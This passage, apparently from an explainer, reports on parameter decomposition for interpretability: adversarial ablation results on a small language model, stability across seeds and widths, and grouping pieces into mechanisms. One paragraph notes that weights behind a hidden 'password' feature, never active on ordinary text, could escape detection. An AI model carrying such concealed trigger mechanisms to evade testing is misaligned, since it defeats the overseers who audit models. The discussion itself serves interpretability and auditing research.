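The results for another toy network were less clear-cut. The older method had divided its output matrix into about 100 components, whereas the newer one found 50 pieces that seemed to act as a single unit. The researchers had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect. They attribute the older result to a poor setting, so a setting could change the list of parts even in a network small enough to study exhaustively.

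*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the random method to a single layer of GPT-2 small. But random removal can miss the worst cases. In the table's first row, if *r* is random for both P and the leftover, the average squared error in each output entry is 1/6, compared with 1 in the worst case. With many spurious pieces, random errors mostly cancel out, so the gap grows. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a search that adjusts the values of *r<sub>c</sub>* step by step to make the output error as large as possible.

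### What survives in a small language model

Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were in use at the end, meaning that each had an average importance above one millionth. Each position in the text needed 205 pieces on average. Those 205 pieces contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% as many as the matrices.

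The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts of the list. The last column gives the share of its training after which the original model had been equally good:

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
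| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The leftover is small. The average square of its entries is 0.0000024, and leaving it out raises the loss by only 0.01. The low figures further down are harder to judge. Gao and colleagues reported 10% for GPT-4 with a dictionary at one layer, whereas here the pieces replace every layer at once. The comparison favours the pieces, but GPT-4 is too different a model for it to establish much.

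The results under adversarial removal were much worse. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. Guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give at most 10.8, so by step 160 the model was confidently wrong, even though the search could weaken only pieces that the input supposedly didn't need.

The decomposition therefore isn't mechanistically faithful by the strict definition. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this definition is too demanding because features in superposition interfere with each other. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each randomly add 0.01 or −0.01 to some output. Their sum is typically about 1 in size, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 50, even if every piece is genuine.

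To limit this, they made the adversary use one set of *r* values for a whole batch of 128 texts, so that it couldn't exploit the noise in a single text. The collapse at 160 steps happened despite this restriction. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they think a substantially better result is achievable.

An adversary also makes the test for circuits harder. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces that predict a closing angle bracket after a pair of letters. When they tested only for sufficiency, 14 pieces were enough, but the prediction failed completely under adversarial removal. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, the circuit they found with an adversary had 162 pieces. In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post about the work, they say this casts some doubt on circuits from most other methods, which don't use an adversary.

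### Whether extra room produces extra pieces

In dictionaries for GPT-2, the number of stable latents almost doubled each time the width did. To see whether pieces of the weights multiply in the same way, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces, from about 19,500 to 156,000. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They counted a piece as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens, which gives a lower figure than the earlier 9,972. In transcoders for the same model, the number of live latents grew roughly in line with the dictionary's size.

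Splitting doesn't help because removing any combination of unneeded pieces has to leave the output intact. A transcoder can replace a broad latent with several narrow ones because each is inactive when it isn't needed. A narrow piece of the weights has to be harmless at any strength on every input that doesn't need it, and a spurious piece like P isn't. The earlier method, which removed pieces only at random, also didn't split them when it was allowed more pieces.

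They also checked for splitting by comparing the directions in which parts write. In per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. This is weaker evidence than the flat count, because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and even between runs of the same size, the average piece's closest counterpart had a similarity of only 0.48. Many pieces probably had no match, so they couldn't be counted as split.

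The transcoders' results also varied more with the test conditions. The pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every arrangement tried. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the model's output, the best raised the loss by only 0.18. But transcoders trained on clean inputs raised it by about 3 when each layer's input included the errors of the layers before it.

#### The same number of pieces, but different ones

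The stable count would be more convincing if separate runs found the same pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition with different random seeds and measured how similar each part was to its closest counterpart in another run:

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions the pieces write (*u*) | 0.48 |
| Directions the pieces read (*v*) | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 |
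| Per-layer transcoder latents, usual training | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoder latents, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |

The figure for whole pieces is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. Untrained pieces score only 0.01 on that measure, so the runs do share something. Still, the runs resemble the two mouse atlases, which had similar totals but few one-to-one matches.

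Runs might disagree for a harmless reason, which is that some pieces always work together. If every input to the doubling matrix used both entries, nothing would favour A and B over P and Q, and different runs could produce either pair. Grouping the pieces that work together should then make the runs agree, but the grouped components had an average similarity of only 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set.

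### Grouping, data and model size

A mechanism may need several pieces from different matrices, so a list of pieces isn't yet a list of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces by description length, the principle that also offers a way to decide when to split a latent. For two equally common pieces among *k*, merging shortens the description if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

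Here *q* is the chance that one piece is important when the other is, and α sets how much a longer description of a single input matters. With 10,000 pieces, the method merges the pair if *q* is above about 13% at α = 1, or above 60% at α = 10. The researchers didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because the pieces were fairly interpretable on their own. The method compares importance only at the same position in a text, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act on different words.

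A piece's importance depends on the text researchers use to judge it. In the forum post, the researchers say the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token. Mechanisms that are never active in the training text pose the opposite problem. The weights behind the invented network's password feature would have to be somewhere in the sum, but they would have no importance on ordinary sentences. They could end up in the leftover or among the roughly 29,000 pieces that count as unused. Researchers would at least know where to look, which they couldn't learn from a dictionary trained on the same sentences. But they would have no examples to show what those weights do, and the network would still pass every test on ordinary text if the weights were removed.

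It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models, although its developers describe it as more or less ready for models people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained it on one matrix from each of three models. They then asked a language model judge to pick out the odd example from five, four of which activated the same piece. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen 3 8B. For the two larger models, its accuracy stayed close to chance even when only pieces with higher importance were counted.

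These results come from a competing team's training runs, and better settings might improve them. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai's own method scored 57 to 68% on the same test. It learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text. However, it does not require the pieces to add up to the original weights, so its list could miss a mechanism that ordinary text never activates.
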